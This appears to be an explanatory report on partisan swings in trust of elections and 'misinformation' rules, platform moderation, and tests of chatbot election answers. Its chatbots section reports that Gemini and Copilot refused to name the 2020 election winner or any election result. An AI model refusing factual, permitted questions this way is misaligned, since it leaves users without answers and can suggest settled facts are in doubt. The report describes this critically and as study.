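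Surveys by the Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections show how quickly winning or losing can change a party's trust in elections. Just before the 2024 election, 89 percent of Democrats trusted that officials would count votes accurately nationwide, and far fewer Republicans did. Just after Trump won, the figures were 82 percent for Republicans and 77 percent for Democrats, according to Declare News. The gap had slightly reversed without any change in how the country counts votes. The effect later wore off. *Surveying Public Trust in American Elections*, based on responses from 11,406 eligible voters in December 2025 and January 2026, found that confidence in the coming midterms had dropped to about 65 percent in both parties.

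In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. For its *Survey*, States United Democracy Center, a pro-democracy advocacy organization, worked with YouGov to question the same 1,222 people just before and just after the vote. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56 to 73 percent in about two weeks. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34 to 39 percent. Because the same people answered both times, the change among Democrats can't be due to the second poll happening to reach more trusting ones.

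The San Diego center found a much larger Republican swing, partly because its comparison goes back to 2024. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Republicans trusted the midterm count, down about 30 points from after Trump's victory. Kousser thinks swings of about 10 points either way would be healthier.

Politicians' statements probably account for some of the difference. States United Democracy Center's earlier analysis, *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections*, attributed the shifts after 2024 to both ordinary post-election effects and changes in how public officials talked about elections. In October 2026, ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* reported that most Americans were not confident Trump would accept a Republican defeat. He accepted it on election night, but a few days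 later he asked online whether anybody believed the election was honest. The San Diego results don't separate the effect of losing from the effect of that message.

People trust the count of their own vote more than the national count. For more than 20 years, Pew's post-election surveys have found about 90 percent of voters confident in the count of their own vote and about 80 percent in the count across the country (Bowman, 2026, *Will votes be counted accurately?*). After the 2026 midterms, nearly all Democratic voters and 81 percent of Republican voters were confident in the count of their own vote (Van Green, 2026, *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*). Many of the Republicans who doubted the result therefore seem to think the problem was somewhere other than where they voted.

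Under these conditions, a chatbot rule that depended on public acceptance would treat "Did officials count the votes accurately?" as contested in October, settled in late November, and perhaps contested again a year later, with a different party objecting. A single poll isn't enough to tell a swing like this from a lasting change.

### The 2020 result

Republicans' doubts about the 2020 result have lasted much longer. Soon after that election, only 22 percent of Republicans had confidence in the national count, according to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology poll cited by NPR. *Washington Post* and University of Maryland polls found that the share of Republicans who considered Biden's election legitimate fell from 39 percent in December 2021 to 31 percent in December 2023, even though Republicans had won the House of Representatives in between. An unusually strong winner effect could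 explain the low confidence soon after the election, but not this later decline. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Omer Yair used several methods designed to expose insincere survey answers and found that most of the stated belief in fraud was genuine, not just an expression of loyalty to Trump.

The evidence on the result is clear. *Lost, Not Stolen* (2022), a report by eight conservatives who included former federal judges and Republican senators, counts 64 court cases that Trump and his supporters brought in six states. Thirty reached a hearing on the merits, and Trump's side won only one, in Pennsylvania, over far too few votes to change the result. Courts dismissed another 20 before such a hearing, and the plaintiffs dropped the other 14. Defenders of the fraud claims often object that judges threw the cases out on technicalities, which is true of some of them.

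Recounts and audits were consistent with the courts' rulings. Georgia counted its presidential ballots three times, once entirely by hand, and Biden won each time. In Wisconsin, Trump's campaign paid for a recount in the two largest Democratic counties, and Biden gained 87 votes. Arizona's Republican-led Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a company with no experience of election audits, to examine Maricopa County's ballots. The company's hand count widened Biden's lead by 360 votes.

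Some people did commit fraud. In 2021 Associated Press reporters looked for every potential case in the six states Trump disputed and found fewer than 475. Biden won those states by a combined 311,257 votes. Even if every suspect ballot had been a fraudulent vote for Biden, removing them would have cut his margin by about 0.15 percent.

The evidence therefore settles who won the 2020 election. A model should say plainly that Biden won and that fraud did not decide the outcome. Whether Georgia should have sent out so many absentee ballots is a separate question, and the model can describe both sides of it.

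A rule to defer to "official sources" may not produce these answers reliably. The states' certified results and Congress's count show that Biden won, but the President, who has led the executive branch since January 2025, says otherwise. This resembles the difficulty with the CDC, except that here the official record is fixed and public.

### What the platforms banned and then allowed

Social media companies had to write rules about the 2020 election before chatbots were common. YouTube waited until December 9, 2020, the day after the legal deadline for states to settle disputes over their results. It then banned new videos claiming that widespread fraud or error had changed the outcome. This is a sensible way to decide when a factual question is settled, because YouTube could rely on a date set by law and didn't have to judge public opinion.

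YouTube withdrew the ban on June 2, 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos. It said that the removals curbed some misinformation but might also restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence". It did not say that the fraud claims had become more plausible. The concern about speech is serious, since millions of voters believed the claims and a presidential campaign was about to begin. The claim about violence is harder to assess because YouTube published no data to support it. The company kept its rules against misleading people about how to vote. It also still banned false fraud claims about certain German and Brazilian elections, so for a time it treated the same kind of falsehood differently depending on the country.

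Twitter had already stopped enforcing its rule against false claims about the 2020 election in March 2021, and later explained that it had designed the rule for the period around an election. In 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook, began letting political advertisers say that the 2020 election was rigged, though they still could not cast doubt on an upcoming one.

Platforms also let suspended users return. Twitter restored Trump's account in November 2022, and Meta and YouTube followed in early 2023. All three had cited the risk of violence when they suspended him after his supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In September 2025 Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube would give creators a chance to rejoin if it had terminated their channels under election and COVID-19 rules that were no longer in effect. Republicans on the committee had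 long complained that platforms enforced such rules unequally.

These reversals are not precedents for chatbots, because a platform decides which statements by other people to carry, while a chatbot developer decides what its own product tells someone who asks a question. A platform can reasonably carry some false statements for the sake of open debate, and YouTube can host a video claiming that an election was stolen without endorsing it. The argument for letting users speak freely gives a chatbot developer no reason to have its product answer wrongly or refuse to answer.

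### Chatbots that would not name the winner

In June 2024, *WIRED* reported that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not answer when asked who had won the 2020 presidential election. Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search. Copilot also sent users to a search engine. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama answered that Biden had won.

Neither chatbot would give the result of any election in any country, not just the 2020 one. Google had announced in December 2023 that it would restrict election queries as a precaution in 2024, when many countries were voting. Microsoft had a particular reason to worry, because in 2023 the research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found factual errors in about a third of its chatbot's answers about elections in Switzerland and two German states.

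A blanket refusal to answer election questions is simple to enforce, applies equally to every party, and can't send anyone to the wrong polling place. But it depends only on whether a question is politically sensitive, so "Who won in 2020?" gets the same refusal as "Whom should I vote for?", although the first has a factual answer. In one respect, this is worse than treating the 2020 result as contested, since a model that presented both sides would at least mention the certified result and the court rulings. Someone who already suspected fraud could reasonably take the refusal as a sign that the result was still in doubt.

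The precaution also remained in place after the reason for it had passed. In March 2025, four months after the presidential election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined many political questions and had trouble identifying the president. Google attributed one of the errors to confusion over Trump's nonconsecutive terms and said it was working on a fix.

By September 2026, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot no longer refused all election questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave seven chatbots 24 election prompts each that month or shortly before, and many of Gemini's and Copilot's answers summarized and cited news coverage of the campaigns. These answers don't establish how either chatbot now responds to questions about the 2020 election.

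The companies' published election policies mostly concern what users may do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning, election interference and efforts to discourage people from voting. Anthropic loosened its rules in September 2025. The new rules ban deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters, but allow more ordinary political discussion. Neither policy covers how a model should answer someone who asks whether the 2020 election was stolen. For OpenAI, that answer follows from the Model Spec's instruction to rely on evidence for factual questions.

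### Tests before the 2026 midterms

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot received the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent.

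Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers. Meta had raised a similar objection to a test of election answers in 2024. The objection is fair in principle, since a company can add election links and extra instructions to its public chatbot that the developer version lacks. But the nonprofit says it got comparable results from Claude's ordinary website, which makes Anthropic's explanation less convincing. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

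Almost nobody disputes the answers to these questions in principle. The law sets the registration deadline, which is the same for Democrats and Republicans in the same county. But the facts change, sometimes very late. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing the Postal Service to make changes that would restrict mail voting, and the Supreme Court did not let the plan go ahead for the midterms. A model with information about the order but not the ruling could have told a voter, in neutral language, that mailing a ballot was no longer possible. A rule to answer directly helps only if the model can also look up current information. McQue also reports that some chatbots recommended candidates, which is a different failure because people strongly disagree about which candidate to choose.

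NewsGuard tested whether chatbots cited twelve websites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers, or 48.2 percent, cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. One of the sites, the Alaska Independent, had registered its web address less than four months earlier. Anyone who saw that name in a chatbot's answer would have had little reason to suspect that a political group was behind it.

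The 48.2 percent is probably much higher than the rate for ordinary election questions, because NewsGuard chose prompts connected with these particular sites. The ranking of chatbots is also unreliable. ChatGPT cited such a site in 17 of its 24 answers and Claude in 12 of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels untrustworthy sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The finding about missing labels is stronger, since all seven chatbots had nearly the same fault.

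Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which could explain the imbalance even if the models had no political preference. A Republican user would still have seen three times as many citations to left-leaning sites as to right-leaning ones, with almost nothing to indicate who was behind them.

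## How did "misinformation" become a partisan word?

A model needs rules on subjects such as vaccines and elections, and developers may use the word "misinformation" in those rules, for instance when they tell the model not to spread it. The word usually means false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is wrong. Many conservatives now associate the word with censorship, so a rule against misinformation can sound partisan to them even before a model applies it.

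Both parties used this vocabulary in the late 2010s. The Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, investigated Russian disinformation (deliberate misinformation) on social media, and Dictionary.com made "misinformation" its word of the year for 2018. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans now say government should take steps to restrict false information*, 60 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats thought in 2018 that protecting freedom of information mattered more than having the government restrict false information online. By 2021 the Republican share had risen to 70 percent, while 65 percent of Democrats favored government restrictions.

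The table gives the percentage who wanted restrictions, even if they meant some loss of freedom of information. The latest figures come from Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025). Some of the earlier ones come from summaries by The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news outlet, and FIRE, a free-speech organization.

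| Pew survey | Government: Republicans | Government: Democrats | Partisan gap | Companies: Republicans | Companies: Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 37 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| 2021 | 28 | 65 | 37 | at most 39 | 76 | at least 37 |
| 2023 | 39 | 70 | 31 | 48 | 81 | 33 |
| 2025 | 43 | 58 | 15 | 47 | 73 | 26 |

Pew asked about restricting "false information". The Washington Stand reports the same answers as support for "government censorship" and puts the word "false" in quotation marks. A reader of both descriptions might not realize they refer to the same survey.

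The gap over government action has more than halved since 2021, but this may have more to do with who runs the government than with misinformation. Pew Research Center points out that Democrats' support for restrictions was highest when Joe Biden was president and lowest under Donald Trump. A Democrat who trusted Biden's officials to decide what was false may not trust Trump's. The gap over technology companies has closed less and is still more than twice what it was in 2018.

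Other surveys fit this pattern. IGC (2026), a civics institute at Florida State University, found that 57 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats wanted uncensored speech on the internet in 2025, compared with 67 and 31 percent in 2022. Change Research (2026) found in late 2025 that 37 percent of Republicans and 30 percent of Democrats thought the government should have a role in overseeing or regulating the major platforms. That question covers much more than false information, including children's use of social media.

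None of these polls measures how people react to the word "misinformation" itself. The evidence for that comes from how politicians, officials and news outlets use it.

### From labels to accusations of censorship

In 2020 social media companies began applying their rules to prominent politicians. Fortune's *The perils of letting social media titans correct misinformation* (2020) describes how they flagged or deleted several of Trump's posts, including one that called COVID-19 "less lethal" than flu. That October Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story based on emails from a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter, and Facebook limited the story's spread while it waited for fact-checkers. Twitter soon lifted the block, and other newspapers later authenticated some of the emails.

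*Does the public support fact-checking social media?* (Rich, Milden and Wagner, 2020) found that a majority of Republicans supported fact-checking politicians in general, but not Trump, while large majorities of Democrats supported both. Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020) reported that Republican politicians accused Facebook and Twitter of censoring conservatives, while Democratic politicians accused the companies of doing too little about disinformation.

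The federal government then gave critics a much easier target in April 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Opponents immediately compared it to the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *1984*. The department suspended the board after three weeks and later abolished it. On January 20, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". In it he put "misinformation" in quotation marks and accused the previous administration of using the fight against it as a cover for suppressing lawful speech.

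### Facebook's rule on the origin of COVID-19

Critics of misinformation rules often cite Facebook's ban on claims that the coronavirus was man-made. They have a good case, although the usual version of the story leaves some things out.

*An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020) explains that early in the pandemic Facebook removed false claims that could lead to imminent physical harm, such as that drinking bleach cures the virus. When independent fact-checkers rated other claims false, Facebook added a warning label and showed the posts to fewer people. In April 2020 it labeled about 50 million posts and other items, based on around 7,500 fact-checking articles.

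On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, Facebook extended the list of claims it would remove. The additions included "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured", along with claims that vaccines cause autism and that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine. The company described them all as "debunked" and said it might remove accounts, pages and groups that repeatedly shared these claims.

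Researchers had strong evidence against the claim about autism but much less on the origin of the virus. Nobody had found the animal that passed it to humans or shown that a laboratory possessed it before the outbreak. Most scientists favored a natural origin, but there was no consensus, according to a March 2021 article in The Nation Thailand. A WHO team was still in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began, when Facebook announced the ban. The team presented its first conclusions the next day and called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely.

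On March 30 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, weakened that conclusion by saying that the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis extensively enough and that "all hypotheses remain on the table" (UN News, 2021). In May, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* asking for a proper investigation of both possibilities.

On May 26 President Biden announced that he had asked the intelligence agencies to look further into the virus's origin. Facebook withdrew its ban the same day, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. The ban had lasted 107 days, during which no one had discovered direct evidence of engineering or of a leak. A week later Greenberg (2021), in *No, emails to Fauci don't show early agreement that virus was man-made*, rated false a claim that a fellow scientist had told Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious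 disease expert, that the virus looked manufactured. One credible researcher had raised the possibility but said it needed more work.

The main change by May was that scientists and politicians were more willing to take the question seriously. Facebook said it withdrew the ban because investigations were under way, but they had also been under way in February. The company had treated an unresolved question as settled from the start. Partisan drift therefore doesn't explain the original mistake, though the mistake probably contributed to the drift.

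"Man-made" is also narrower than "leaked from a laboratory". A natural virus that researchers collected from a bat and released by accident would not be man-made, so a post claiming this had happened did not break the rule as written. Ordinary users and hurried moderators may well have missed the distinction. The claim that China built the virus as a weapon is narrower still. Dawn reported that US intelligence agencies, in a later declassified review, dismissed that claim but considered both a natural origin and a laboratory leak plausible.

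An internal Facebook email helps explain how the ban came about. NCLA (2023), a legal group that represented people suing the government over online censorship, published it among its court exhibits. In July 2021 an employee told Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, that the company had acted under pressure "from the administration and others to do more". It had removed four claims that several fact-checkers had rated false, without its usual assessment of harm. "We shouldn't have done it," the employee wrote.

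Other exhibits suggest that Facebook used its own judgment in responding to the White House. In April 2021 officials wanted it to remove a humorous post that discouraged vaccination. Staff wrote that their policies did not allow this and planned to cut the distribution of such posts by 25 percent instead. They listed stronger options for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, but warned that removing people's expressions of doubt could make them suspect a cover-up. Zuckerberg later complained that the administration had "repeatedly pressured" the company (Attenborough, 2024, *How Zuckerberg censored Covid on Facebook*). In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the lawsuit because the plaintiffs could not show that the government, rather than the platforms' own judgment, had caused the restrictions they complained of. The court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

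The origin of the virus remains unresolved. In 2023 American intelligence agencies reported no direct evidence of a laboratory incident but could not rule one out (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Report*). The Central Intelligence Agency leaned toward a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 an expert group convened by the WHO complained that it still lacked much of the information it needed, and WHO (2025) said both spillover from animals and a laboratory leak must stay under consideration.

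A year later the Office of the Director of National Intelligence went much further, treating a laboratory leak as established fact in *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Not all the documents it released support that confidence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes one in which analysts found that the Wuhan laboratory had the ability to create such a virus, but did not conclude that it had done so or that a leak had occurred. U.S. Right to Know has long campaigned for more disclosure about the laboratory hypothesis, so it had no obvious reason to play the document down.

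A chatbot that deferred to official bodies could have called the man-made theory false in February 2021 and a laboratory leak certain in 2026. On both dates, it would have been better to say that nobody knows and give the evidence for each possibility. To do that, a model has to distinguish claims that lack evidence from claims that strong evidence contradicts, and putting both under "misinformation" makes them easy to confuse.

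### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. Zuckerberg said the program "too often became a tool to censor", according to Boston University's *Americans Expect Social Media Content Moderation* (2025).

The fact-checkers rated claims but could not remove posts, and Meta chose the consequences. But a warning label and a smaller audience still matter to the person who wrote the post, and Facebook had used fact-checkers' ratings as grounds for removing claims about COVID-19's origin. Zuckerberg's complaint therefore has some basis, although it is partly about his own company's decisions.

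*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) notes that about half of Americans already thought in 2019 that fact-checkers were biased, a view much more common among Republicans. AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, argued that Pew's 2025 survey results supported both Trump's executive order and Meta's decision. That is a generous reading, because 60 percent of adults in the survey still wanted technology companies to restrict false information, down from 65 percent in 2023.

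Boston University's poll found that 85 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans considered it acceptable for platforms to remove inaccurate public health information. The university's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* reports that 73 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans favored fact-checking, but only 48 percent of all respondents supported Meta's replacement for it. Republicans look much more tolerant of moderation here than in Pew's surveys, probably because Pew reminds people that moderation can limit freedom.

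The replacement, which Meta launched in April 2025, follows a system called Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write short corrections to posts, and other users rate them. X once counted these ratings by majority, but raters tended to support their own side, so it adopted a "bridging" algorithm that favors notes with support from people who usually disagree. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts each rating like this:

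*predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The program estimates all these numbers from past ratings, without data on anyone's party. Suppose viewpoints run from −1 to 1. If a rater at 1 likes a note at 1, the last term already explains the rating, so it adds little to the note's estimated helpfulness. But if raters at both 1 and −1 like the same note, a shared viewpoint can't explain the result, and the estimate rises. X publishes the note once the estimate is high enough.

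This makes it hard for one party to impose its corrections on the other, but it also means that when one side's raters refuse to endorse a note, readers don't see it, even if its evidence is excellent. *Community Notes* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of bridging algorithms and cites research showing that X publishes only about 10 percent of the notes people write. The problem is worst on polarizing topics, according to ISD, a research organization that studies extremism.

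Participation is also uneven. X's most active raters are the most polarized, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) describes simulations in which excluding a tiny fraction of them changed which notes appeared. AI accounts now write notes too, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 such notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters approved 18.0 percent of them for publication, compared with 8.9 percent of notes by people.

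### How a neutral rule can have unequal effects

Platforms can punish conservatives more without being biased against them, though conservatives often cite the difference as proof of bias. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who shares ten false stories in a month, and that 2 percent of Party A's supporters and 8 percent of Party B's do so. The platform will suspend Party B's supporters at four times the rate of Party A's without considering their politics. But the definition of "false" could still be biased, so the fairness of the outcome depends on who decides which stories are false.

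Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues investigated this in *Nature* in 2024. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) explains the design. The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had posted #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded which news sites these users had linked to before the election. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

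Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites to measure the quality of the links. Because fact-checkers may lean left, the researchers also used ratings from a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* notes that the pattern remained when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The balanced panel also gave the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* relatively high marks, so it did not simply mark down every outlet that conservatives read. Seven other datasets, with people from 16 countries, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

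The balanced panel is a good response to the question of who rates the sources, but other uncertainties remain. Nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended each account. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, the company removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, and some of the suspensions in the study may have been among them. The ratings also apply to whole websites, so they don't account for true stories on unreliable sites or false ones in respected newspapers. Ordinary people may distrust a small site partly because they have never heard of it.

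The timing also matters, because Trump's supporters had an obvious reason to share stories about a stolen election in late 2020. Reason's article suggests that Democrats probably shared more dubious explanations for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. The researchers warned that the pattern might differ at other times and that people who post political hashtags don't represent their parties. They argued that unequal suspension rates alone can't prove bias by Twitter, though they did not rule it out.

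In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) analyzed 218,382 English-language Community Notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, instead of relying on professional fact-checkers. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the person followed, and used a language model to read recent posts when their methods disagreed.

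| Community Notes | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The difference was largest for health, where Republicans had written 81.9 percent of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest for the economy, at 63.7 percent. The difference does not appear to result from Republicans posting more, since Democrats had written the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts.

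Note writers may look harder for errors in Republicans' posts, which could explain some of the gap in helpful notes, but probably not all of it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites evidence that they do write more notes on Republicans, whereas people who only request notes tend to target Democrats. A bridging algorithm can't fully correct for this because it only filters the notes that people write. But if users had proposed equal numbers of notes on each party's posts and the approval rates had stayed the same, Republicans would still have received about 1.5 times as many helpful notes as Democrats. Excessive targeting would also tend to produce weak notes that raters reject, yet raters approved a larger share of the notes on Republicans' posts.

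Democrats' misleading posts may more often be the kind that raters disagree about, such as a true statistic without its context. Academic research neglects such claims too. According to an article in Scientific American, researchers can safely study obvious falsehoods from fringe websites, but invite accusations of bias when they study claims that are misleading without being plainly false. The article's examples of neglected falsehoods are about Trump, so its criticism was not a defense of Republicans. Still, if the parties spread different kinds of misleading claims, a count of obvious falsehoods will not compare them fairly.

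Likewise, if one party's supporters ask a chatbot more questions that assume something false, a model that corrects every false assumption equally well will correct those supporters more often. To make the correction rates equal, a developer would have to leave some errors uncorrected or have the model object to true statements. Testers can learn more by checking whether the model corrects comparable false claims that favor each party.

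### The dispute over research funding

Misinformation researchers have become political targets. A *New York Post* story accused the *Nature* paper of inventing "fake science" to justify censorship, according to an October 2024 column in The Columbian. The column says researchers have lost funding, received subpoenas and seen their centers close. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, canceled many grants and said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if others could use that research to restrict protected speech.

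The argument for the cuts is that taxpayers should not have to fund research that helps platforms or officials suppress their lawful opinions. The ban on claims about COVID-19's origin shows this worry is reasonable, since the people deciding what was false sometimes didn't know. But cutting research by subject also removes work that could reveal such mistakes. Without studies with balanced panels, for example, conservatives would find it harder to show that a platform's list of unreliable sites was unfair.

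In 2025 the administration sought evidence through a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into whether platforms restrict users for their opinions. David Rand, who worked on both studies of unequal enforcement, was among the researchers who responded, according to MIT Sloan. Responses collected by Tech Policy Press included the argument that recommendation algorithms tend to reward right-leaning content, so suspensions alone give an incomplete picture of how platforms treat conservatives.

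### The word in a technical standard

The dispute has also reached the documents that companies use to manage risks from AI. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The guide covers topics including safety, privacy and harmful bias. NIST developed it over several drafts, with public comments and workshops.

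On July 23, 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan cited no new findings about the risk that AI systems might spread false information. The administration objected on political grounds, saying it wanted AI systems to protect free speech and be free of what it called ideological bias.

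NIST has not yet published the revised framework. *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject, said in June 2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised" and still offered it for download. In August another NIST page repeated the White House's instruction and described the update as in progress. NIST had released other guidance in the meantime, including an April 2026 concept note on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

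If NIST deleted the word "misinformation", companies would still need to know how often their models state falsehoods and how easily someone could use them to produce fake news stories. NIST could describe these risks with terms such as "factual errors" and "deceptive content", which are more precise and currently less partisan. But if it removed the guidance along with the word, companies would lose advice about risks that exist whichever party is in power.

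If a company has promised to follow NIST's framework without naming a version, the revision will change its commitments. Naming version 1.0 would tie them to the 2023 wording.

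## What goes wrong when the rules stay fixed and the issue moves?

Suppose a developer had written a specification in 2019 that listed childhood vaccination as settled, named the CDC as the authority on vaccines and told the model not to spread misinformation. Few people in either party would have objected. The same text would now cause several problems. The examples below use invented prompts and answers to show the effects of real changes.

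### Five ways an old rule can fail

A list of settled topics can go out of date. Suppose the list includes "childhood vaccination" and a parent asks, "Should my state stop requiring the MMR vaccine for school?" The model might answer, "No, because unvaccinated children put others at risk." In 2019, large majorities of both parties agreed with that. By 2025, only about half of Republicans did, so the same answer now takes a partisan side. The list was wrong from the start, since school requirements are a policy question, but nobody had much reason to complain while both parties agreed.

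When a model is instructed to follow a named authority, its answers can change if the authority changes its position. If a model told to follow the CDC had looked up the agency's web page in October 2025, it would have answered "Do vaccines cause autism?" with "No." A month later it might have answered, "Studies have not ruled out a link," though neither the instruction nor the research had changed.

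When a specification uses a phrase such as "reliable sources" without naming any, a model's training determines which sources it relies on. If a parent asks, "Does my healthy four-year-old need a flu shot?", a model trained on text from 2024 would probably answer, "Yes, the CDC recommends one every year." A successor trained on text from 2026 might say yes and cite the American Academy of Pediatrics, or might answer, "That is a decision to make with your doctor." Each answer relies on a source that many people consider reliable. Comparing the old and new versions of the specification would not reveal this change, because the wording is the same in both.

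A word such as "misinformation" can become associated with one party. If someone asks what Meta changed in January 2025, the model might reply, "Meta ended a program that protected users from misinformation." A conservative may now read that as a defense of the program. "Meta stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States" describes the same event without the partisan association.

Test questions can also reflect an earlier dispute. A developer writing an election test in 2022 would have included a user who insists that Trump won in 2020. That question is still good, but by July 2026, Democrats were almost as likely as Republicans to doubt that the coming midterms would be fair. A Democrat might have asked, "Trump is going to rig the midterms, isn't he?" A model could pass the whole 2022 test and still reply, "Yes, he almost certainly will." Old sample answers do more direct harm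 because models learn to imitate them in training. If the approved answer from 2024 includes the CDC's advice from that year, a grader who follows it will mark down a model that correctly reports that the advice has since changed.

### A changed world or a changed model

In most of these examples, the text stayed the same while public opinion, an agency's position or the associations of a word changed. The flu example is different because the change came from within the company, which released a new model that applied the same phrase differently. That could happen even if nobody outside the company had changed their mind.

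A developer can tell whether the world or the model has changed by putting the same question to the old and new models on the same day. If the answers differ, the model has changed. The world has changed if both models give the usual answer but people have begun to object to it. Often both have changed, since new models learn from newer text. Web search complicates the comparison, because an old model that looks things up can give a new answer without anyone having altered it. The developer also needs to have kept the old model, or at least its answers.

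### A test of settled and contested questions

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used 7,500 conversations to test how six AI systems treat settled and contested questions, and whether their answers depend on the user's politics. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, preregistered the study, publishing the plan before collecting the data so that the results couldn't influence the method.

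The plan set target answers on a scale from 0 to 10. For abortion and Catalan independence, both contested, the target was anything from 4 to 6. For climate change it was 10, meaning agreement with the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans. For Nazism it was also 10, meaning clear condemnation. Pineapple on pizza, where nothing is at stake, had no target and served as a comparison. The plan is in effect a small specification, and it uses both of the tests that OpenAI's wording combines. Timoneda justified the neutral range for abortion with opinion surveys and took the climate change target from a report by the United Nations' climate science panel.

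In most conversations, a scripted user spent seven messages revealing a randomly assigned view, such as strong opposition to abortion or mild doubt about climate science. The user then asked a direct question ("So should abortion be legal?") and pressed twice for a straight answer. Other users asked the question without revealing a view first. Including these users, there were 25 combinations of topic and user, and each of the six systems had 50 conversations per combination.

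Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers. Both were also among the systems tested, which could have biased the scores, but the main findings held when Timoneda recalculated the results with each judge alone. The judges agreed on 93.9 percent of answers, and their scores correlated at 0.74 with those of a human who checked 700 answers.

Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if the system gives no view of its own, even if it describes both sides at length. Under OpenAI's rule for moral questions, the model should generally withhold its own view, so a high number in the first two columns of the table is not a fault. The last two columns give average scores, with a target of 10.

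| System | Abortion: no position (%) | Catalan independence: no position (%) | Climate change: strongly skeptical user | Vaccine safety: user with no stated view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 9.98 | 9.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 96 | 9.82 | 8.44 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85 | 70 | 6.78 | 6.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 35 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 75 | 9.97 | 9.62 |
| Gemma 4 | 100 | 100 | 9.47 | 10.00 |

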